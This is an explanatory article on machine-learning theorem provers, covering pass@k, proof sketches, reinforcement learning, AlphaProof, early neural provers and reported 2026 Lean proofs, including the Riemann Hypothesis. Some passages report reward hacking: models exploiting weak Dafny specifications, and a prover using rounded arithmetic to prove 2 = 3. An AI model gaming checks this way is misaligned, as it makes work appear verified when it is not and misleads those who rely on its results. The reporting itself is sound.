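If a prover has a 2% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt (p = 0.02), its chance of proving it at least once in 100 attempts (k = 100) is 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

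Applying the formula to a benchmark's average p overestimates pass@k because p varies between theorems. Suppose a prover averages 2% because p is 0.2 for a tenth of the theorems and zero for the rest. A hundred attempts will prove nearly all of that tenth and none of the rest, so pass@100 is about 10%, whereas the formula gives 87%. A first failure makes it more likely that the theorem is one the prover cannot prove, so attempts at a randomly chosen theorem are not independent.

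The error can be large. One model tested by Lample and colleagues proved 61.0% of a validation set in 8 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have proved about 98% in 32 attempts (1 − 0.39^4 ≈ 0.98), but it proved only 65.4%.

k also doesn't measure computing time. At pass@32, a prover that writes whole proofs generates 32 pieces of text, while Wang and colleagues' prover runs 32 tree searches of up to 8,192 rounds each. Their evaluation of 244 problems took about three hours on 32 graphics cards, or roughly 44 card-seconds per search.

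### Sketches, repair and divided work

The longer a proof, the less likely a model is to write it without a mistake. A proof sketch splits the work into lemmas, which are smaller statements that together imply the theorem. Here is one in Lean:

```
theorem two_mul_le (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a^2 + b^2 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ (a - b)^2 := by sorry
  have h2 : (a - b)^2 = a^2 - 2 * a * b + b^2 := by sorry
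  linarith
```

The word `sorry` stands for a missing proof. Lean accepts it with a warning and checks the rest, including whether `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, can derive the theorem from `h1` and `h2`. So the prover learns whether the lemmas are enough before it tries to prove them. The search component of *Aristotle* (2025) takes a block of Lean code and tries to replace every `sorry` with a proof.

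Proving lemmas separately can greatly raise the chance of success. Suppose a theorem needs four lemmas and a model has a 20% chance of proving each one. It proves all four in a single attempt at the whole proof with probability 0.2^4 = 0.0016, so 40 such attempts succeed about 6% of the time. If it instead makes ten attempts at each lemma, it proves any given lemma with probability 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89 and all four with probability about 0.63. This assumes a good sketch, since no number of attempts will prove a false lemma.

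In repair, the model revises a failed proof instead of starting again. Lean reports where the proof broke, what went wrong and often which goal remained, and the model uses this information to make changes. The attempts are no longer independent, so each one can build on the last. However, the model can get stuck adjusting the details of an argument that cannot work.

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, compared repair alone with a system that also splits tasks. The system divides a Lean task into subproblems, hands them to specialised models and splits a subproblem again if it is too hard. Another component stops any line of work that it judges is not making progress. With the same underlying model, the pass rate on a pilot set of verified-programming tasks rose from 46.2% with repair alone to 69.2% with this system. On a larger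 benchmark, a version of the system solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks. Results on tasks from a real cryptography library remained weak.

Agents can divide a long proof in the same way. A coordinating agent writes the sketch and sends each lemma, with its assumptions, to a different worker. The workers can run in parallel because each needs only the statements of the other lemmas, not their proofs. They don't have to check one another's proofs, since the kernel checks the assembled proof. But if one worker finds that its lemma is false, the coordinator has to change the sketch, and some of the other workers' proofs may become useless.

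### Training on proofs that check

People have written too few formal proofs to train a strong prover by imitation alone. Expert iteration lets the prover produce more. The prover searches for proofs of statements that lack them, keeps those that the proof assistant accepts, and trains on the goals and tactics they contain. The improved model then searches again and can prove some theorems that were previously too hard. Wang and colleagues ran five such stages on about 25,000 competition problems, raising the search budget from 512 to 8,192 rounds per problem as training went on.

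A valid proof can still be a poor training example, because search often leaves in steps that contribute nothing. Kripner and Straka could shorten 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic by deleting such steps. In their experiments, Lample and colleagues always got better results from training on only the shortest proofs than from training on all of them.

Reinforcement learning is the more general method. The model makes attempts, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that the reward in theorem proving is typically binary, with 1 if the checker accepts the completed proof and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers applied reinforcement learning to theorem proving before they used language models for it. In *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018), Kaliszyk, Urban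 and colleagues trained a prover on its own earlier attempts, and it solved over 40% more problems than a baseline prover within the same number of inferences.

One common method, group relative policy optimisation, samples several attempts at the same problem and compares each reward r with the group's average:

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so training makes the successful proofs more probable and the failed ones less so. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

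For this reason, a prover needs a supply of statements at the right difficulty. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.5, a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures 99% of the time, compared with only 15% when p = 0.02. Expert iteration has the same problem, since a theorem yields no examples until the prover finds a proof, and yields little new once the prover always solves it. As the prover improves, the developers need harder problems to replace those that have become too easy.

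Tan used this method to train models to write verified Dafny programs. The models learned to exploit weak specifications in some tasks. After Tan removed those tasks, training with several rounds of checker feedback raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

The reward also affects how the proofs are written. Wang and colleagues trained their critic to count each tactic as a one-unit penalty, whatever the tactic does. Later versions of the model took fewer steps, partly because they chose more useful intermediate claims, but also because they put several operations and solver calls into each tactic. A proof with fewer steps can therefore take as much computing time as one with more.

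### How AlphaProof works

AlphaProof, a Lean prover from Google DeepMind, applied these methods on a very large scale. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in November 2025, more than a year after AlphaProof's best-known result.

To get enough problems, the developers first trained a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean, starting from about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. They then had it translate problems that already had a reliable Lean version, and used AlphaProof to try to prove the two versions equivalent. Translations proved equivalent became new training data. The finished translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, several for each problem.

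On a test of 50 Olympiad problems, the translator was right on its first try 60% of the time. A mistranslation does little harm in training because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove it.

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It learned first from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 pairs of goals and tactics in Mathlib. For each goal it proposes six tactics and estimates V, which is minus the number of tactics still needed. The search uses the selection formula given above, with

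Q = γ^(−V−1) and γ = 0.99.

A goal that is one tactic from completion has Q = 1, and one that is 51 tactics away has Q ≈ 0.61.

When a tactic leaves several subgoals, AlphaProof favours the one that looks hardest and passes the lowest V back up the tree. So if one subgoal needs three more tactics and the other five, the pair counts as five tactics from completion, not eight. Hubert and colleagues say this encourages splitting goals into subgoals of similar difficulty. The search also samples more tactics at goals it visits often. With the constants in the paper's supplement, a goal gets its second set of six tactics after about 2,150 visits.

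A program called the matchmaker chooses the training problems and asks AlphaProof to prove half of them and disprove the other half. Hubert and colleagues give a selection weight of 1 to new problems and to those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. The weight falls to 0.1 for problems that remain unsolved after eight attempts and to 0.001 after twelve successful proofs in a row. The matchmaker never chooses a disproved statement again. Each problem starts with a budget of 250 search rounds, which grows by 17% for every recent failure, so eight failures raise it to about 880.

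AlphaProof trained on the proofs and disproofs it found and discarded its failures. One in ten training examples still came from Mathlib. This phase used about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one day's work by one of Google's AI chips), and translating the problems used another 100,000. The training also reduced the amount of search needed. The final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search rounds, while earlier versions could not reach that rate even with far more rounds.

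### Training on variants of the test problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can train on the problem itself. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. It then writes variants of the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof trains on these variants and the original problem, so it can learn from proofs of the easier variants before it can prove the original.

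Hubert and colleagues tested both ways of using more computing time on 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Method | Average computing time per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
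| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Each gain takes much more computing time. Increasing the time from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, adds about 11 points on each benchmark. Increasing it from 12 hours to 500 days, another factor of 1,000, adds 15 points on the IMO problems and 17 on the Putnam problems. The results also vary by subject. At the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

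### The 2024 Mathematical Olympiad

Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July that its systems had solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO. The team had stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand.

Some of the problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions such that…". For these, Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to disprove each one in a search of up to ten minutes. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6. After two to three days of training on variants of each problem, it proved all three. Only five human contestants solved problem 6. AlphaProof did not solve problems 3 and 5, both in combinatorics.

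Problem 4 was a geometry problem. Mathlib lacked much of the material needed even to state such problems, so the team used a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, which solved it. Each problem is worth seven points, and the two systems together scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof earned 21 of those points with three proofs, all given full marks by the independent judges, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers.

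The conditions differed from the contestants' two sessions of four and a half hours. The hand translation probably mattered less, because in a side experiment the automatic translator also produced correct versions of the three problems that AlphaProof solved. Problem 5 was much harder to translate, and the experts had not managed it by the end of the first day. Tan reports that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal level in 2025.

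Smaller groups have since rebuilt parts of the method with much less computing. On miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school-competition problems, Kripner and Straka reached 50.8% in 16 attempts with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing time. Wang and colleagues reached 79.9% in 32 attempts after 60 GPU-days of reinforcement learning, not counting the computing used to pretrain the language model they started from. AlphaProof scored 96.3% with two TPU-minutes per problem. The gap is much wider on harder problems. Wang and colleagues' prover solved 21 of 660 Putnam problems, or 3%, while AlphaProof solved 27.9% of its own Putnam test set, again with two TPU-minutes per problem.

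## What did the first neural provers show?

Before 2016, learned fact selectors mostly relied on hand-designed features. One of them was part of MaLARea, a system that, according to Blaauwbroek and colleagues, alternated between proving theorems and learning which facts to select. In 2016, DeepMath and Holophrasm tried to do without such features. DeepMath used neural networks to select facts, and Holophrasm used them to guide the whole proof search.

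### DeepMath

*DeepMath* (Alemi, Chollet and colleagues, 2016) trained neural networks to choose facts from the Mizar library for E, an automatic prover. The team trained and tested the networks only on the 32,524 of the library's 57,917 theorems that automatic provers had already proved when given suitable facts. They held out about a tenth of these at random and used 2,742 of the held-out theorems for the final test. For each test theorem, a network ranked all earlier statements. E then tried to prove the theorem from the top 16, the top 32 and so on up to the top 1,024, with at most two minutes per try.

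The baseline was a nearest-neighbour selector with hand-designed features. The best neural selector averaged the scores of two networks. With 16 facts, the prover E proved 24.6% of the test theorems using the baseline and 30.5% using the best neural selector. With 1,024 facts, it proved 65.1% and 67.9%, a difference of 76 theorems. With 64 facts, each network alone did slightly worse than the baseline.

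The first network processed each statement character by character. It handled rare symbols poorly, and 60% of the distinct words in the library occurred fewer than ten times. The second network therefore represented each symbol by the vector that the first had computed for the statement defining it. Adding hard negatives (useless facts that the network had ranked above a useful one) to the training data doubled the number of theorems that E could prove from 16 facts.

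The baseline was a learned selector that used hand-designed features, so the experiment tested whether a network could replace those features rather than whether learning helps. A network did slightly better than the baseline. The two approaches also found different proofs. Together, the second network and the baseline proved 74.3% of the test theorems. Two of the selectors helped E prove 823 theorems outside the test set that no automatic prover had proved before.

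### Holophrasm's three networks

Holophrasm worked in Metamath, a proof assistant in which every step applies an earlier theorem after replacing its variables with expressions. Polu and Sutskever illustrate this with the goal 3 + 2 = 5. The prover can apply the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. Matching the theorem's conclusion to the goal makes A equal to 3 + 2 and C equal to 5, but leaves B open, so the prover has to invent it. The library's proof uses 4 + 1, which leaves the goals 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, the second of which is the definition of 5.

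Whalen (2016), in *Holophrasm*, gave each part of this work to a separate network.

| Network | Task | Training data | Result on test steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Choose the theorem to apply | Steps in human proofs, each with four wrong theorems | Right theorem ranked first 55.3% of the time, in the top 20 87.4% |
| Generative | Write expressions for the open variables, such as 4 + 1 | Human steps that needed such expressions | All correct 39.1% of the time with one candidate, 57.5% with 20 |
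| Payoff | Estimate whether a goal can be proved | Goals from human proofs, and goals left by wrong steps that the other networks proposed | 77.6% classified correctly; always answering "no" scores 62.1% |

The relevance network turned the goal into a vector v and each theorem T into a vector w_T. It then gave T a probability proportional to exp(vᵀ W w_T), where W is a learned matrix. Holophrasm computed the theorem vectors once and stored them, as ReProver and LeanPremise later did. The generative network wrote expressions one token at a time, as later tactic generators did. The payoff network served as a critic, although some of the goals it learned to reject may have been provable.

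The search also resembled later ones. It chose steps by a score much like the one in Monte Carlo tree search. If a step left several subgoals, it worked on the least promising one, as AlphaProof does. It considered about one more candidate step for every three visits to a goal, and rejected any step that led back to an earlier goal on the same path. Whalen left out two parts of the later method: pretraining the networks on other text and training them on proofs that Holophrasm had found.

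Whalen randomly divided the library into 21,786 theorems for training, 2,711 for validation and 2,720 for testing. Each theorem got several searches with different numbers of candidates, and each search stopped after 10,000 passes through the tree or five minutes. Holophrasm proved 388 test theorems, or 14.3%. It proved 45.1% of the 457 test theorems near the start of the library, but only about 8% of the other 2,263. The proofs it found took a median of 17 passes.

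The networks could not make an invalid proof valid, but the program around them could have accepted one. On his GitHub page for *Holophrasm*, Whalen describes a known bug in the code that enforces Metamath's restrictions on variables, and tells users not to trust any proof until Metamath itself has verified it.

### DeepHOL

In *HOList*, Bansal, Loos and colleagues (2019) presented a prover called DeepHOL and a testing environment built around the proof assistant HOL Light. They judged that Holophrasm had mostly proved very simple theorems, especially in propositional logic. Their benchmark had 29,462 theorems, including most of the lemmas from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. They used 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

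DeepHOL's network ranked 41 tactics for each goal, then ranked the library's theorems as arguments for those tactics. It could not write new expressions, so it could not produce the 4 + 1 in the earlier example. Its input included only the statement to be proved, not the statement's assumptions. DeepHOL used a simple search that expanded every open goal in turn and stopped after 100 goals or 300 seconds.

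The reported results are for 3,225 validation theorems, mostly in analysis. HOL Light's built-in automatic prover proved 6.1% of them without library facts and 9.2% with facts a network had chosen. DeepHOL proved 31.7% after learning only from human proofs. DeepHOL had an advantage because it could try many tactics, while the built-in prover was a single tactic applied once.

Bansal and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning in rounds. In each round, DeepHOL attempted 2,000 random training theorems on 1,000 processor cores, and successful proofs joined the training data. Before adding a proof, the system removed every library fact that a tactic did not need and kept those facts as hard negatives. A network of the same size now proved 36.3% of the validation theorems, and a version that chose facts to suit the tactic proved 38.9%. The team compared several variants on these same theorems,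 so the best figure may be slightly too high. Early trials without human proofs produced weaker provers.

DeepHOL also proved 752 of 2,000 theorems (37.6%) sampled from the Kepler project, although its reinforcement learning had not used theorems from that project. Evidently, many lemmas in a large project are routine enough for this kind of prover.

### GPT-f

GPT-f replaced Holophrasm's three networks with one language model, which wrote the theorem to apply and all the substitutions as a single piece of text. Polu and Sutskever later trained the same model to predict whether a goal could be proved. They used about 38,000 Metamath theorems, holding out about 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The next table gives the share of validation theorems proved with four searches per theorem.

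| Training | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath proofs only | 29.0% | 31.6% |
| After pretraining on web text | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| After further pretraining on code | 33.6% | 41.6% |
| After further pretraining on code and mathematics instead | 34.8% | 42.6% |
| Plus two rounds on its own proofs | 38.3% | 43.2% |
| Plus two rounds on its own proofs, with a value function | 40.7% | 47.2% |

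Pretraining on ordinary text and mathematics added 11 percentage points for the larger model and 6 for the smaller one. An even larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 42.4%, no better than the one with 700 million.

Training the larger model on its own proofs raised its score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 theorems. The gain reached 4.6 points when the model also learned a value function from goals that earlier searches had proved or failed to prove. For this model, learning which goals were promising seems to have helped more than seeing additional proofs. Each round took about 20,000 GPU-hours of proof search.

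GPT-f proved 56.2% of the test theorems, compared with 21.2% for MetaGen-IL, the best earlier Metamath prover. Part of the difference came from a larger search. Raising the number of attempts per theorem from 4 to 32, with 256 expansions in each, increased GPT-f's validation score from 47.3% to 56.5%. Evaluating the larger model with only 4 attempts per theorem still took about 1,000 GPU-hours, or roughly one GPU-hour per theorem.

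The model could learn a new kind of proof from a few examples. Metamath has no tactic for arithmetic, and a proof that adds two nine-digit numbers takes about 48 steps. Without examples of such proofs in its training data, the larger model proved 12% of 100 test additions. With 100 examples it proved 76%, and after two rounds of training on its own proofs, 92%. Division was harder, and the model's scores at the same three stages were 5%, 32% and 47%.

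GPT-f also contributed proofs to Metamath, the library it had learned from. Polu and Sutskever used it to search for new proofs of theorems already in the library, kept those shorter than the existing ones and checked that they used no extra axioms. The library's maintainers accepted 23. After asking six experts and looking for similar contributions to other libraries, Polu and Sutskever concluded that no deep learning system had contributed proofs to a formal library before.

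### HyperTree Proof Search

Lample and colleagues combined a pretrained model, a critic and tree search, and updated the model while the search was running. Their provers loaded a new copy of the model every five minutes, whereas expert iteration typically completes a large batch of searches before retraining. More frequent updates led to faster progress and better final results.

The paper's best-known figure, 82.6% on Metamath, is the share of validation theorems that the system proved at least once while training on their statements, though without seeing their human proofs. On theorems kept out of this training, it proved 72.4% in 32 attempts, compared with 61.2% for the model before online training.

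More attempts alone do not explain the improvement. In a smaller experiment, Lample and colleagues let a fixed model try the validation theorems as many times as a model that kept learning. The fixed model levelled off at 66%, while the learning model passed 74% after seven days and was still improving.

In Lean, the gain in accuracy was less certain. The system proved 41.0% of the miniF2F test problems in 64 attempts, and a Lean version of GPT-f proved 36.6%, a difference of about 11 of the 244 problems. The saving in computing time was clearer. One version of the system reached 38.9% after 230 GPU-days of training, while GPT-f had used 2,000.

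The third test used Equations, an environment the team wrote for proving mathematical identities from elementary rules. After training on randomly generated theorems, the model proved at most 36% of 160 textbook identities. With online training on the identities themselves, it proved 91.3%. Its first proof that sin(2π + x) = sin(x) took 353 steps, and it later found one with 69.

An early version of Equations checked equations between constants with rounded arithmetic, and the model learned to exploit this. To prove 2 = 3, the model transformed the two sides until they became exp(−exp(exp 2)) and exp(−exp(exp 3)), which are so small that the computer rounded both to zero. The model could then prove any statement. Lample and colleagues fixed this by allowing numerical checks only on fractions, which a computer can calculate exactly.

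A similar problem occurred in Lean without any fault in the checker. The model proved a problem from the 2001 Mathematical Olympiad whose formal version was wrong. The person who translated it used natural numbers, for which Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, and this made the problem easier. The proof was valid for that version but failed on the corrected one.

### Which scores can be compared?

These percentages do not form a single series. The table shows how much the tests differed.

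| System | Test theorems | Search limit per theorem | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath | 2,742 from Mizar, all proved automatically before | Seven runs of E, two minutes each | 67.9% |
| Holophrasm | 2,720 from Metamath | Several searches, five minutes each | 14.3% |
| DeepHOL | 3,225 from HOL Light | One search of 100 goals or 300 seconds | 38.9% |
| GPT-f | About 1,000 from Metamath | 32 searches of 256 expansions | 56.2% |
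| HyperTree Proof Search | 1,000 from Metamath | 32 searches of 10,000 expansions | 72.4% |

DeepMath's score is far higher than Holophrasm's, but its test left out the 44% of Mizar theorems that no automatic prover had proved. If E proved none of those, 67.9% of the test set would correspond to about 38% of the library. Results on DeepMath's data may not be comparable with each other either. *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning* (2019) describes an experiment on the same 32,524 theorems, with a different random split, where the task was to separate about eight useful facts from eight useless ones for each theorem. A score on that task does not measure how many theorems a prover could prove.

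The three Metamath results are easier to compare with one another, but the library grew between 2016 and 2020, each team drew its own random test set, and the search limits differ greatly. Even before online training, Lample and colleagues' model beat GPT-f by 61.2% to 56.2%, a lead they credit to their search method. Their searches could also expand about 40 times as many goals, which may explain some of it.

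Comparisons within a single experiment are more reliable. DeepHOL, which used learned guidance, proved far more library theorems than HOL Light's hand-built prover. DeepMath's gain was narrower and was measured against another learned selector, so it showed only that networks could replace hand-designed features. Controlled comparisons in DeepHOL and HyperTree Proof Search also show that training on proofs a checker had accepted could produce a better prover.

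None of the five projects proved an important new mathematical result. Their test theorems came from proof libraries, textbooks or competitions. Their long proofs were long mainly because the steps were so small. Polu and Sutskever note that arithmetic that takes dozens of steps in Metamath can usually be done with one tactic in other proof assistants. The tests covered mathematics rather than working software, so they gave no direct evidence about whether a learned prover could handle the invariants of a system like seL4.

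### What researchers expected

Alemi and colleagues expected better training methods to help more in theorem proving than in less structured fields. Polu and Sutskever compared theorem proving to Go, where programs had improved by playing against themselves, and thought that significant progress might be possible. In 2022, Lample and colleagues were more cautious, writing that proving all of miniF2F "remains elusive" and that searches on existing collections of theorems would probably not supply enough training data. They thought automatically generating new theorems was likely to be a future milestone. AlphaProof has since solved nearly all of miniF2F, after training on statements that a language model had translated from ordinary mathematics.

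## What can learned provers prove in mathematics now?

In 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of problems that mathematicians had tried to solve for decades. The most famous is the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of it that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. Most older benchmarks are far too easy to measure systems of this strength.

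### Benchmarks

AlphaProof scores 96.3% on miniF2F, leaving about nine of the 244 problems unsolved. The benchmark can therefore no longer separate the strongest provers, but it is still useful for small ones.

Wang and colleagues' small prover solved only 3% of PutnamBench, a set of formal versions of Putnam problems. AlphaProof's best score on its own Putnam set, 56.1%, dates from 2025 and is at best a lower limit for current systems. The live competition is a cleaner test because no model can have memorised the answers. AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom, solved 8 of the 12 problems in the most recent Putnam competition, according to *About* by the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, Aristotle reached gold-medal level and ByteDance's Seed Prover reached silver.

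A harder benchmark, lean-eval, launched in June 2026, according to the Lean FRO's history. Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* asks for problems that Lean users can state mostly with existing Mathlib definitions, plus perhaps a page of extra material. The problems should be hard but usually not open, preferably with a published solution in ordinary language. The organisers hoped that publicly available models would be unable to solve most of them at launch. A solution doesn't have to be readable, but it must be correct and pass Comparator, a tool that checks whether a submission proves the stated theorem.

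The organisers usually dropped a problem if a single query to Aristotle solved it, so Aristotle's score will understate its ability relative to other systems. The leaderboard has also attracted work well beyond textbook exercises. In July 2026 it received a 1.2-million-line disproof of Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, written with human guidance. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had announced in May that a language model had resolved the conjecture, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts.

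### Open problems

In May 2026, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Nexus, a system that had autonomously found proofs for nine Erdős problems. Erdős posed hundreds of problems, some famous and others hardly studied, so the count alone is a poor measure of how hard these nine were. Earlier in the year, Axiom's system for formal mathematics proved Fel's conjecture, and a similar system, Math, Inc.'s Gauss, formalised the solution to the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, which people had already proved.

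General language models produced most of the results that followed. According to the Lean FRO's history, an internal use of ChatGPT 5.5 produced a new Lean-verified proof about Ramsey numbers in April. In August, OpenAI published Lean proofs with its announcement of progress on ten research problems. GPT-6 Astra then helped to show that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, also with a Lean proof. In September, Anthropic announced a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was autoformalization rather than discovery because Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s.

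On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem asks whether a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, for instance by reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents addressed a version in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI had fully formalised its results in Lean. In November, AFP reported that mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but still had not fully vetted it (carried by Gulf News in *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*).

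Human mathematicians supplied much of the approach. The European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that the solution follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were taking a similar approach and posted their results on the same day. Buckmaster had Lean proofs of the three results they made public, and held back a fourth because its verification was unfinished. He accused an OpenAI researcher of pressing him to drop Alpöge as a co-author, which the researcher denied. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

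On 6 October, OpenAI released a much larger collection of 722 manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), many with Lean proofs. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. The Next Web (October 2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. When a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician mainly has to confirm that the formal statement is the right one and rerun the checks, whereas each of the others needs a referee to read the whole argument.

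One result announced that day was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who had not expected to see this result proved in his lifetime. On closer reading, he found that the proof used many ideas that people had already tried but never managed to put together.

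### The Riemann Hypothesis proof

The Riemann zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

for complex numbers s with real part above 1, and a standard method extends it to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann Hypothesis is the claim that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. This matters for prime numbers because the zeros determine the error in the usual estimate of how many primes there are below x,

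Li(x) = ∫₂ˣ dt / log t.

There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is too high by about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error never exceeds a constant times √x log x.

Claude had already worked on the Riemann hypothesis in the summer. Anthropic says Claude failed to resolve it but found a new result about the zeta function as a by-product, which Anthropic's mathematicians examined and a Lean version confirmed. Alpöge's four-page note of 20 November describes a second effort, which Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos* summarises as 20 dated steps between 6 October and 16 November.

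Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Hindustan Times explains that Stepanov relied on calculus in a way that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that step with a sequence of transformations, and he credits Claude with working out how many the argument needed. In outline, the finished argument bounds one large quantity from above and below. The largest term is the same in both bounds, so it cancels and leaves a limit on the error in counting primes that is strong enough to imply the hypothesis.

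Alpöge says he chose the direction and the analogies to explore, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them might make no sense. He published only the Lean code because he considered the written version unreadable. He put the written version's length at more than 250,000 pages, although International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says he later apologised for a joke about that figure. The code is known to have 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, as HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports, or about 87 times as many lines as the seL4 proof.

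### How the Lean community checked it

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct." The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Mathlib's development, endorsed the joint statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes it at length.

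Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions about any proof described as verified in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists them: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. The joint statement covers the same four points.

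The statement comes from Mathlib, whose definition is short enough to read in full:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, the statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. The condition that s is not 1 is a precaution. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere. Mathlib includes a proof that the value assigned there is not zero, so the definition would mean the same without the condition. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the project that added this theory to Mathlib, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. Number theorists had therefore settled the wording before Claude produced a proof, and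 Alpöge had no chance to weaken it.

Dozens of people compiled the library without errors. Each build produced the same export file of 61,570,595,788 bytes, which contains the finished definitions and proofs but none of the programs that built them. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland documented his own checks on a public page. A rebuild on a machine with no network connection matched the file byte for byte, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Checking the export is safer than relying on compilation alone, because Lean source files can run code while they compile, and malicious code could interfere with the result.

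The checkers used two independent comparison tools to confirm that the library proves Mathlib's statement and not a similar one. Sutherland also found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists them as `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second makes related objects equal when a construction groups them, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. The third lets a proof pick an object from any non-empty collection without specifying which. If Claude had left a step unfinished with `sorry`, or had assumed the hypothesis, the list would have included another axiom.

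A fault in Lean's kernel could still have let a bad proof through. Lean FRO (2026) encourages programmers to write their own kernels for this reason, since two independent programs are unlikely to share a bug. Several of them had checked Alpöge's proof by 22 November:

| Checker | Written in | Result by 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | Accepted every module separately; still checking the full export |
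| nanoda | Rust | Accepted the full export in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | Accepted the full export in about 3 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | Accepted every module, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |

The joint statement adds that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. (ENTER.CO attributes this guarantee to nanoda instead of con-ron, but Mint's account follows the statement more closely.) Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science (2026). Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong at "approximately zero". The proof could be wrong only if several independently written programs shared an error that this proof triggers.

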